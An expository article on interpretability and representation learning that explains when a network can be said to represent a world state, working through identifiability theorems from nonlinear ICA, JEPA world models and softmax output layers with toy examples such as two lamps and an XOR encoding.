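# When does a neural network represent a state of the world? Identifiability and the evidence for world-model claims

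## What it means to say that a network represents a state of the world

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In a layer with a thousand neurons, the activations form a vector, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space. That vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in this sense, which is weak because every layer has a representation of every input.

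The stronger use of the word concerns things outside the network. Researchers report that a network trained on game moves represents the position on the board, or that a language model represents where a city lies. The board position and the city's location are world states. An encoding is a particular way of mapping the values of a world state to activations, and the same state can have many encodings. One neuron could hold latitude in degrees. Latitude could also be a weighted sum of the activations of forty neurons, or be scrambled across them like an encrypted file. People disagree about which of these encodings count as representing the state. In *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) concede that there may be no single concept of representation that even they would all accept.

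### Two lamps

A world with only two lamps illustrates the difficulty. The variable a is 1 when the first lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and b is defined the same way for the second lamp. The four combinations occur equally often. In the layer of interest, network A has two activations, (a, b), and network B has two activations, (a, a XOR b), where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of the lamps is on.

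| First lamp (a) | Second lamp (b) | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The four states produce four different vectors in both networks, so anyone with this table could work out the state of each lamp from either network's vector.

If the readout must be linear, it takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "on" when the sum exceeds a threshold. In A, such a readout can recover the second lamp by putting all the weight on the second activation and using a threshold of one half. In B, no choice of weights or threshold works. With weights u and v and threshold t, getting all four rows right would require 0 ≤ t, v > t, u + v ≤ t and u > t. The second and fourth conditions add up to u + v > 2t, while the first and third add up to u + v ≤ 2t, a contradiction.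 A linear readout can get three of the four rows right, for instance by outputting "on" whenever either activation is 1, which fails only when the first lamp is on and the second is off.

Whether B represents the second lamp depends on the reader. For a reader of unlimited ability, both networks represent both lamps and whether they differ. For a linear reader, A represents the two lamps, while B represents the first lamp and whether the two differ. A reader that can multiply two activations can recover the second lamp from both networks, because b = a + c − 2ac, where c is B's second activation. Any two of a, b and a XOR b determine the third, so b is not inherently more basic than the XOR. The lamps have priority only because an electrician wired them separately.

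*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) generalizes this relativity by defining information with respect to a family of predictors. An intercepted encrypted message has high classical mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use none of it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, whereas in classical information theory processing can only preserve or lose information. A layer that turned B's activations into A's would create a bit that every linear reader downstream could use. In the standard biological example, given by Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only later stages of processing put it in a form that a simple decoder can read.

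The usual argument for a linear readout is that it approximates what the next layer, or the next brain area, can extract in one step. This approximation is a guess, and Baker and colleagues point out that it can be wrong in both directions. Single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, which makes a linear readout too strict a test. Neural connections are also sparse, so a readout that draws on every neuron may be too generous.

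Unlike the lamps, a layer with thousands of activations has room for a, b and a XOR b side by side. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that language models often contain linear readout directions for the XOR of two features. In the paper's own toy model, both the basic feature and the XOR were linearly readable, but the XOR needed much larger weights, so a fitting procedure that penalises large weights would tend to favour the basic feature. The size of the effect in real models is less clear. In the online discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one reader tried a different language model and got above 90% accuracy on each of two features but no more than 75% on their XOR. The "either activation" rule also gets 75% on the lamps, so this result is no evidence that the model encoded the XOR linearly.

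### When two encodings count as the same

A third network, C, has activations (a + b, b − a). Neither activation equals b, but half their sum does. C's four points form A's square, rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged. Most people would say that A and C encode the lamps the same way apart from the choice of axes, and that B does something different.

To say precisely that a network represents a state, one has to list the changes to the encoding that one will ignore. Encodings that these changes turn into one another form an equivalence class. A state is identifiable up to that class when the evidence fixes the class, even if it cannot single out one member. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines this formally. Let h be the map from the true state to the activations, including any sensors and layers in between. The network identifies the state up to a set of transformations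 G if h belongs to G. In the paper's example, the state is a circuit's temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Activations of (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) identify the four quantities up to reordering and rescaling. If each activation is instead a different linear mixture of all four, and the mixing matrix is invertible, the network identifies them only up to a linear map.

The word "identifiable" also has a second sense, which doesn't refer to the world. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a representation identifiable when independent training runs produce the same one up to a simple group of transformations. A representation can be identifiable in this sense even if it encodes something other than the state the researcher had in mind.

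Four groups of transformations come up again and again, here from narrow to wide:

| Changes ignored | Form | What they preserve | What they can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Reorder the activations and multiply each by its own nonzero constant | Which quantity each neuron carries, up to relabelling | The order and units of the neurons |
| Rotation, usually with reflection | h → Qh, with Q orthogonal | Distances and angles between activation vectors | The meaning of any single neuron |
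| Invertible affine map | h → Mh + s, with M invertible | Straight lines, dimensions of subspaces, whatever a linear readout with a constant term can recover | Distances and angles |
| Any invertible map | h → φ(h) | Which inputs receive different activations | Everything about format |

The groups are not strictly nested, because stretching one axis more than another is a rescaling but not a rotation. But the affine group contains both of the first two groups, and the last group contains the affine group. A and C are the same up to an affine map. A and B are the same only in the last row, because an affine map keeps opposite corners of a square opposite, and the step from A to B swaps two neighbouring corners.

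Part of the case for each group of transformations comes from how networks work. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the narrowest group for ReLU networks. Reordering the neurons of a layer leaves the network's function unchanged if their connections move with them. So does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant. A claim about the size of neuron 7's activation therefore depends partly on arbitrary choices of numbering and scale. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) argues for a wider group. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, and that matrix can undo any invertible linear map applied to them.

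Kornblith and colleagues, as Klabunde and colleagues recount, objected to this step because training is not invariant to linear maps, and because all full-rank representations come out as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs. They thought rotations captured the practical differences better. Both sides have a point, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) seems right to conclude that the choice of group is part of the claim. A wide group leaves few properties to assert, but with a narrow one we may mistake an accident of coordinates for a fact about the network. For example, the statement that a model's direction for truth is at right angles to its direction for sentiment survives rotation but has no fixed truth value under affine equivalence.

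The permitted readouts also have to match the permitted changes. Otherwise, as Lee and Kondor (2026) observe in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a property can look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another although the information is identical. For example, a readout confined to single neurons can detect the second lamp in A but not in C. Linear readouts with a constant term avoid this problem under affine maps, because new weights and a new constant can give every input the same score as before. This explains why the literature so often pairs linear readouts with affine equivalence, but it gives no reason to believe that networks tend to use linear encodings, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis.

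### A definition of "world model"

People often say a network has a world model when it encodes the state of whatever generates the data, but the phrase has other meanings too. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting the next state from the current state and an action as the core of a world model, and notes that in computer vision the phrase often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a less demanding definition, which covers the current state but not the rules by which it changes.

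It has the following parts. There is a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into input data: a camera, say, or people writing reviews. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into the activations of some layer Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those into the output. There is also a space M of modelled states, a function φ₁ from the world to M, and a readout g from the layer to M. The layer contains a world model if, for every state w of the world,

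g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w).

There are two ways to get from the world to the modelled state, and they must give the same result. In the lamp example, one way is to photograph the room, run the first part of the network on the photograph and apply the readout. The other is to look at the second lamp directly. The equation is meant to hold to a good approximation, since hardly any network is perfect.

Without further restrictions, any layer satisfies the definition, because for any function g of the layer we can define φ₁ as the output of the first path, which makes the two paths agree. Fixing φ₁ in advance as "the second lamp" helps only a little. Finding an arbitrarily complicated g that works would then show that the input contained the information and that the early layers had not destroyed it, which is mainly a fact about the data. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from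 classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. For g, these might be linear maps or the values of single neurons. For φ₁, they suggest functions that a person can understand, and admit that this class is vague.

A simple readout can still succeed for trivial reasons, so they add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result. This excludes more than one might expect, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many facts, including geography. Similarly, if one records a single number at each step from a smooth dynamical system with n variables, then by a theorem of Takens, under mild conditions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings already contain a smoothly deformed copy of the full state. Finding such a copy inside a network that predicts the next reading is therefore less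 impressive than it looks. A second condition, "emergent", excludes states that one can read just as simply from the output, such as sentiment in a network trained to report sentiment.

The "causal" condition requires that some varying aspect of the output be a function of the modelled state. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Holding that neuron at zero produced negative continuations, and holding it at one produced positive ones. The neuron did not determine the next character, so the model was causal but incomplete. A world model is "local" if the equations hold only for some states of the world, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems. Even a good fit may leave part of the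 behaviour unexplained. For example, a network trained on the game Othello held the board state but still relied on brittle heuristics.

### Four claims in one word

These conditions separate several things that a paper may mean by "represents", and the lamps are enough to show that they differ.

The weakest claim is that a state is decodable, meaning that a stated type of readout can predict it from the activations. The second lamp is linearly decodable in A but not in B. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), if a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

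A state is computed when a simple readout can recover it from the activations but not from the raw input. Checking this requires looking at the input as well as the activations. If A receives (a, b) from two sensors, one on each lamp, it has copied its input. If the second sensor instead reports only whether the lamps differ, A has computed b, even though its activations are the same. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports an example in trained networks. Small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had to predict a grid of cells in which each new value is an XOR of neighbouring ones. After the first layer, a linear readout could partly recover the neighbours' values but did no better than chance on their XOR. After the next layer, it recovered the XOR with 98.4% accuracy.

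An encoded state is used if the network's output depends on it in the way the researcher describes. If the rest of network A does not depend on the second activation, the second lamp's state is decodable and possibly computed, but not used. Showing that some activations affect the output is not enough, because they may not affect it in the way the researcher describes. For example, neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, drives its snapping at prey, but Baker and colleagues note that researchers still debate what the activity there represents and in what format.

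The remaining claim is that a state is identified, meaning that the evidence fixes its encoding up to a stated equivalence class. The frog example shows that use can be well established while identification remains open. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain region that responds identically to faces and to electrical sockets that resemble faces (actual recordings do show differences). The correlations would fit both a flawed encoding of "face" and a perfect encoding of "face or socket". Philosophers care about the difference because they usually want a representation to be capable of error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists this capacity alongside carrying information and being used. In Li and colleagues' equation, an error is a state of the world for which the two paths give different results, and it counts only if the researcher settled on φ₁ before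 looking at those results.

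## Theorems on recovering hidden variables from observations

Showing that a state is identified requires ruling out every rival encoding that fits the same evidence. Statisticians have worked out when this is possible for a simplified version of the problem, independent component analysis (ICA). In ICA, a world has n hidden variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ), called sources, which vary independently. A fixed function g mixes them into an observation x = g(z), as a room mixes several voices into what the microphones record. The function g is invertible, so x contains all the information in z. The learning algorithm has only samples of x, not g itself, and must find an encoder f for which the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) returns the sources, or at least a member of a stated equivalence class.

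In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a statistical model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. In one of their counterexamples, a program simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and outputting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so (μ, σ) = (1, 2) and (μ, σ) = (2, 4) give the same distribution of flips. More flips would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would not separate μ from σ.

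### Linear mixtures

Suppose first that g multiplies the sources by an unknown invertible matrix. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variances, they cannot be recovered, because any rotation of them gives another set of independent Gaussians with equal variances. Factor analysts were familiar with this problem for decades.

The rotation ambiguity disappears when the sources are not Gaussian. Two independent uniform sources evenly fill a square, here centered at zero. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner. When one new coordinate takes its largest value, the other must be zero, so the two are not independent. More generally, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than its parts are, so one can find the sources by looking for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. This identifies the sources up to permutation and rescaling.

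### A spiral that leaves the data unchanged

With nonlinear mixtures, even non-Gaussian sources don't help. The problem is easiest to see with two independent sources that have standard Gaussian distributions (mean 0, variance 1). Their joint density depends only on the distance r from the origin, so samples form a round cloud. Suppose each point is then rotated about the origin by 90 degrees times r. A point at radius 1 turns by 90 degrees and a point at radius 2 by 180, so (1, 0) goes to (0, 1) and (2, 0) goes to (−2, 0).

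This map, S, twists the plane into a spiral, but it only rotates each circle about its centre, so the points on each circle stay evenly spread. The cloud therefore has exactly the same distribution, and the two new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians. S is also invertible, because each point keeps its radius, which determines the angle needed to rotate it back.

Suppose the true sources are z and the sensors output x = g(z). A second account, with sources z* = S(z) for an invertible S and mixing function g* = g ∘ S⁻¹, gives the same observations because g*(z*) = g(z). An encoder that recovers the sources in one account returns a scrambled version of the sources in the other, and no amount of data on x can determine which account is true.

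The best linear readout of z₁ from the spiral coordinates explains only about 32% of its variance, although a sufficiently flexible readout could recover it perfectly. The data here determine the hidden variables only up to an arbitrary invertible map, which is the widest equivalence class. *SplitJEPA* (2026) makes the same point about states with two blocks of variables, where a nonlinear map can mix one block into the other without losing information.

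Nothing in this depends on the sources being Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved it for any independent sources with a density, by the following construction:

1. Replace each source by its percentile, which turns it into a uniform variable.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
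3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

The output has the same distribution as the sources, but changing any one source changes every coordinate of the output. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so there are infinitely many such alternatives to the true sources. Linear ICA avoids this problem when the sources are non-Gaussian, because the alternatives then require a nonlinear mixing function and linear ICA assumes a linear one.

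Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already proved a stronger result in 1999. As *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) restates it, an invertible map can turn any set of random variables, even dependent ones, into independent standard Gaussians while changing the first variable only by a monotonic rescaling. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as "independent components" of the data, and so do weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. Because any observed variable can be treated as a source in this way, we can't identify the true sources from independence alone.

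The theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have exploitable structure, and that a training method may happen to favour the right solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few variables from which they can reconstruct it. They compared six methods for encouraging one variable per factor, on seven image data sets with known factors such as shape and position. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. None of the scores they could compute without labels reliably identified the good runs. These results are roughly what we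 would expect if training reaches one of several equivalent solutions by chance, though unreliable optimisation could produce a similar pattern.

### Extra information about the sources

Restricting the mixing function can make the sources recoverable, but few such results exist beyond the linear case. Most recovery theorems instead rely on changes in the distribution of the sources while the mixing function stays the same.

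Suppose that the data come in labelled segments. In the first segment both sources have variance 1, and in the second z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. A rival representation rotates the true coordinates by 45 degrees, giving (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The covariance of these new coordinates is half the difference between the two source variances. In the first segment this is zero, so the rival looks as good as the truth. In the second it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the rival's coordinates are no longer independent. For a rotation by any angle θ, the covariance in the second segment is 1.5 sin 2θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs.

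The full theorem has to deal with all invertible maps, not just rotations. Khemakhem and colleagues consider sources whose distribution within each segment belongs to an exponential family with k adjustable parameters per source. They require nk + 1 segments in which the parameters vary in sufficiently different ways. For two Gaussian sources that change only in variance, k is 1, so the theorem needs three segments. The relevant parameter of each source is −1/(2σ²), and its changes from the first segment to the second and third form the columns of a 2 × 2 matrix, which has to be invertible. If both sources have variance 1 except that z₁ has variance 4 in the second segment and z₂ has variance 4 in the third, the columns are (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8), and the condition holds.

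Having many segments is not enough if both variances always rise and fall by the same factor. The columns are then proportional, so the matrix is not invertible. Every segment is a round cloud, and the spiral leaves all of them unchanged.

The proof is short in outline. Suppose two accounts both fit the data in every segment. Write down the logarithm of the density of x under each, and subtract the first segment's equation from the others. The terms that describe how the mixing stretches space are the same in every segment, so they cancel. What remains are linear equations between the squares of the true sources and the squares of the rival ones, and the invertible matrix allows us to solve them:

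(z₁², z₂²) = A(z₁*², z₂*²) + c,

where A is a matrix and c a vector. A further theorem then shows that each row of A has only one nonzero entry. Its proof relies on the fact that squaring is not monotonic, and it also requires the mixing function to have continuous partial derivatives. The result is that the network recovers each source up to relabelling and a separate invertible transformation of each one.

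If the segments differ only in the means of Gaussian sources, the sources themselves replace the squares in this equation. Adding segments then cannot rule out a rotation, because rotating the sources together with all their means fits the observations equally well.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data divided into 40 segments, in which a neural network had mixed five sources. A variational autoencoder that received the segment labels recovered the sources, with an average correlation above 0.95 between its estimates and the true values. An ordinary variational autoencoder with the same architecture did not recover them, nor did two variants designed to separate factors.

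Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extend the method from segment labels to other auxiliary variables, such as the time, the previous observation, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. They train a network to distinguish real pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from shuffled pairs. If 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable affect the sources in sufficiently diverse ways, the network's hidden units recover each source up to an invertible transformation. Gaussian sources that change only in variance are too simple to meet this condition, and a companion theorem gives a weaker result for them. The sources must also be independent of one another given the auxiliary variable, a requirement that an auxiliary variable computed from x tends to violate.

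Other theorems use sparsity or interventions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists both among the ways a world can supply the missing structure. If each hidden variable directly influences only a few others, coordinates that mix the variables will usually seem to influence many, which is evidence against the mixture. An intervention on one source works like the second segment above, but we also know that only one source has changed.

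### Recovery by predicting the next observation

Klindt and colleagues' own theorem uses time and concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks are trained to use the representation of one observation to predict that of a related one, such as the next frame of a video, without reconstructing the pixels. A JEPA can make this prediction trivial by mapping every observation to the same vector. LeJEPA, a version that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by pushing the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

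In the theorem's world, the sources are independent standard Gaussians that drift according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state persists. The encoder minimises the average squared distance between h(z′) and h(z), subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian. Every encoder that reaches the minimum has the form h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

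To see why, one can split any function of the sources into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one observation to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ with itself, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Since the Gaussian constraint fixes the variance of the representation, successive representations are closest only when all of that variance is in the linear part.

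The spiral satisfies the Gaussian constraint perfectly, but its successive values are less correlated than those of the true sources. Only 32% of the variance of its coordinates is linear in the sources. Even if all the rest were quadratic, the correlation would be only 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.81 ≈ 0.84, compared with 0.9 for the true sources. Klindt and colleagues included a spiral that turns twice as fast among their test mixtures, and the trained network recovered the sources up to a rotation.

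They also proved the converse that, among worlds with independent sources, stationary distributions and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution that guarantees linear recovery. For any other distribution, the most predictable features are nonlinear functions of the sources. Gaussian sources are therefore favourable here even though they are troublesome in linear ICA, but the two settings involve different classes of recovery. LeJEPA recovers the sources only up to an unknown rotation, so the result doesn't determine what any single neuron encodes. *DSReg* (2026) tries to recover the individual variables.

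In an experiment with a simulated two-joint robot arm, how well a network recovered the joint angles depended heavily on the training data. Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images from the same renderer, changing only how they chose the angles. With angles drawn from the Gaussian process and ρ = 0.99, the representation and the angles were close to linearly equivalent, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.95. With adjacent frames from a trained agent's movements, a linear readout explained 71% of the variance of one joint's angle and none of the other's. Spacing the frames eight steps apart raised these figures to about 80% and 78%. The agent's movements violated several assumptions at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which one mattered most. But the results suggest that we cannot infer identification from the architecture and training objective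 alone.

### Adding actions

In the theorem above, the world drifts by itself. For planning, a network also needs to predict how the state responds to actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended the result to a world in which

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + ξₜ,

where a is the action, A and B are unknown matrices, and ξ is Gaussian noise independent of the state and the action. An encoder h maps observations to representations, and a predictor F takes a representation and an action and outputs a guess at the next representation. Training minimises

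E‖h(xₜ₊₁) − F(h(xₜ), aₜ)‖²

subject to h(xₜ) having a standard Gaussian distribution. The theorem also assumes that the observation map is invertible, that states are standard Gaussian at every step, that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, and that the predictor is continuous and flexible enough to output the best possible prediction.

Recovery then depends on two margins. The representation margin is calculated from R, the covariance matrix of the predictable part of the next state, Az + Ba. Each coordinate of the state has variance 1, so each eigenvalue of R is the share of variance along one direction that the current state and action can predict. The margin is the smallest eigenvalue minus the square of the largest. The squared term is an upper limit on how predictable any nonlinear feature can be.

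| Eigenvalues of R | Least predictable linear direction | Limit for nonlinear features | Representation margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The last row corresponds to the LeJEPA world with ρ = 0.9. All directions in that world are equally predictable, so both eigenvalues equal ρ² and the margin ρ² − ρ⁴ is always positive. The second row shows what can go wrong when some parts of the state are much more predictable than others.

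The transition margin is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the actions given the state. It measures how much the actions vary for a given state, in the direction where they vary least. If both margins are positive, every global minimum gives h(g(z)) = Qz and F(Qz, a) = Q(Az + Ba), with the same rotation Q in both. Up to this rotation, the network has then recovered the state and how it responds, on average, to every action.

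A negative representation margin, as in the second row, means that the proof does not apply, but recovery may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient and nobody has shown it to be necessary. The constraint on h excludes the obvious rival, which would drop the less predictable direction and encode a rescaled square of the more predictable one. That rival is plausible because 81% of the square's variance is predictable, but a variable and its square are not jointly Gaussian. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the error changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero. Proving that a state is not identifiable requires a rival that does equally well, such as the spiral.

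With the transition margin, such rivals are easy to find. In a one-dimensional world where z′ = 0.8z + 0.6a plus noise, if an agent always chooses a = −0.5z, the best prediction of the next state is 0.8z − 0.3z = 0.5z. A predictor that ignores the action and outputs 0.5z does just as well on this agent's data, although it is wrong about what any other action would do. The data may therefore identify the state perfectly without identifying the rule by which it changes, which matters to anyone who requires a world model to include that rule.

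In principle, a little randomness in the agent's choices removes the ambiguity, but in practice it helps little. Zhang and colleagues show that if the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, a predictor with excess training error δ can have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary more widely. With σ = 0.1, that is a hundred times δ. They construct one such predictor, and training won't necessarily find it. Still, when they simulated agents with little or no randomness, the networks' predictions were accurate for those agents' own actions but poor for alternative actions, and plans based on the predictions missed their targets.

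### How far the theorems reach

These recovery theorems mostly describe the global minimum of an objective averaged over infinitely many samples, which real training does not reach. Klindt and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the loss exceeds the minimum by δ and the Gaussian constraint holds exactly, the squared recovery error is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, the bound is 0.11. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ, it is about 1.7, which guarantees little for two sources whose total variance is 2. Training can also fail because the batches are too small. With 4,096 sources, their linear readout reached an R² of only 0.66 with batches of 256 examples, but 0.999 with batches of 1,024, although the world and the objective were the same.

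The evidence on how much data one needs is weaker. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of sources and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and shrinks as the auxiliary variable becomes more informative. A thousand times as much data should therefore cut the error by a factor of about 32. In the best of Jiang's 15 training configurations, however, the error fell as the number of samples to the power −0.0014, so a thousandfold increase would reduce it by about 1%. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect optimisation and reports that the predictions about the number of sources and the auxiliary variable held up well. Even so, the bound is not yet a usable guide to how accurately a trained network has recovered its sources.

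Invertibility is a strong assumption. A photograph of a ball shows where it is but not how fast it is moving, so no encoder of single photographs can recover the full state, though an encoder of several frames might. Text poses a different problem, because no function from continuous variables to a finite set of symbols is invertible. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery from discrete observations is possible, but they leave a proof to future work.

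The theorems also depend on assumptions about the sources themselves. Klindt and colleagues concede that we cannot tell from observations alone whether the world's hidden variables are Gaussian. The 1999 construction illustrates this, since it can present any data as a mixture of independent Gaussians. Assumptions about how the sources change over time or between segments are more testable, because a wrong model of the changes may fit the data badly. But even a good fit would show only that, if the world is of the assumed kind, the network has recovered the sources.

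Researchers usually check these theorems on simulated data, where they know the sources and can score the recovery. Joshi and colleagues found that the standard scores produce systematic false positives and false negatives when the data or the encoder violate the scores' own assumptions. The mean correlation coefficient, a popular score, pairs each learned coordinate with a source to maximise the correlations, then averages them. It suits recovery up to permutation and rescaling. LeJEPA guarantees recovery only up to rotation, and if a network recovers two independent sources perfectly except for a 45-degree rotation, the score is 0.71, whereas the R² of a linear readout is 1. If the network recovers the cube of each standard Gaussian source, an invertible transformation that the theorems for auxiliary variables allow, the score is 0.77.

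The score can also be too high. Suppose two sources have a correlation of 0.9, and both of the network's coordinates encode only their average. The network scores 0.97 even though it has lost all information about how the sources differ.

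## What identical predictions reveal about a network's internals

The recovery theorems make assumptions about how the world generates its data. Other results make no such assumptions and compare two trained networks that give the same predictions for every input. The two networks may have entirely different weights, but these results limit how much their activations can differ.

### The linear-head theorem

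In many networks, the last hidden layer produces a vector h(x) with d entries, and each possible output i has its own readout vector λᵢ. In a language model, the outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each output's score, or logit, is the dot product h(x)·λᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

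Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks give the same probabilities, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof is short:

1. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outputs i and j. The softmax sums cancel, which leaves h(x)·(λᵢ − λⱼ).
2. The second network, marked with a star, gives the same probabilities, so h\*(x)·(λ\*ᵢ − λ\*ⱼ) = h(x)·(λᵢ − λⱼ) for every input x.
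3. Choose d pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, and stack these vectors as the rows of matrices D and D\*. Then D\*h\*(x) = Dh(x).
4. Both matrices are invertible, so h\*(x) = Mh(x), where M = (D\*)⁻¹D is the same for every input.

Step 3 requires at least d + 1 possible outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in its hidden vectors. If the condition fails, the predictions don't constrain part of the hidden layer. For instance, if every readout vector has a zero in third place, the third activation can take any value without affecting the predictions.

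Lee and Kondor prove a version for networks with equal logits, assuming that the hidden vectors span all d dimensions and that both readout matrices have rank d. They also allow for biases, constants that the network adds to the logits. Adjusting the biases can compensate for shifting all the hidden vectors by the same amount, so the two hidden layers may then differ by an affine map.

The theorem concerns perfect agreement, but trained networks can come close to it. Roeder and colleagues trained a word-prediction model twice with two-dimensional hidden vectors, then fitted a linear map that brought one set of vectors close to the other. They report that the agreement improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

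By step 3, h(x) equals D⁻¹ times a list of log-probability ratios, so any linear readout of the last hidden layer is also a linear readout of the output's log-probabilities. A probe at this layer therefore cannot find anything that an equally simple readout of the predictions would miss. In Li and colleagues' terms, a world model in this layer cannot be "emergent", at least if the full list of log-probabilities counts as the output.

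### Which statements survive a change of coordinates

Suppose a network has two neurons in its last hidden layer and three possible outputs. In a second, otherwise identical network, the first neuron's activations are three times as large and its readout weights are a third as large.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector for input 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Hidden vector for input 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
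| Readout vectors | (3, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) |
| Logits for input 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Logits for input 2 | 3, −2, 0 | 3, −2, 0 |
| Cosine between the hidden vectors | 0 | 0.8 |

The two networks make identical predictions, but the hidden vectors are at right angles in the first and about 37 degrees apart in the second. Their lengths differ too. Experiments on the outputs would not help us choose between the two angles.

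Like any affine map, the stretch preserves linear decodability and the dimensions of subspaces, but not distances or angles. Yao and colleagues list other popular measurements that it does not preserve, including nearest neighbours and the leading principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most).

The stretch also changes readout weights and displacements differently, though researchers often use the same list of numbers for both. In the first network, let (1, 1) be both the weights of a linear readout and a displacement added to the activations to change the output. In the second network, the equivalent weights are (1/3, 1) and the equivalent displacement is (3, 1). The cosine between weights and displacement falls from 1 to 0.6, but their dot product, which is how much the displacement raises the readout's score, is 2 in both networks. Yao and colleagues object to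 the common practice of using readout weights as displacements without stating the geometry that connects them.

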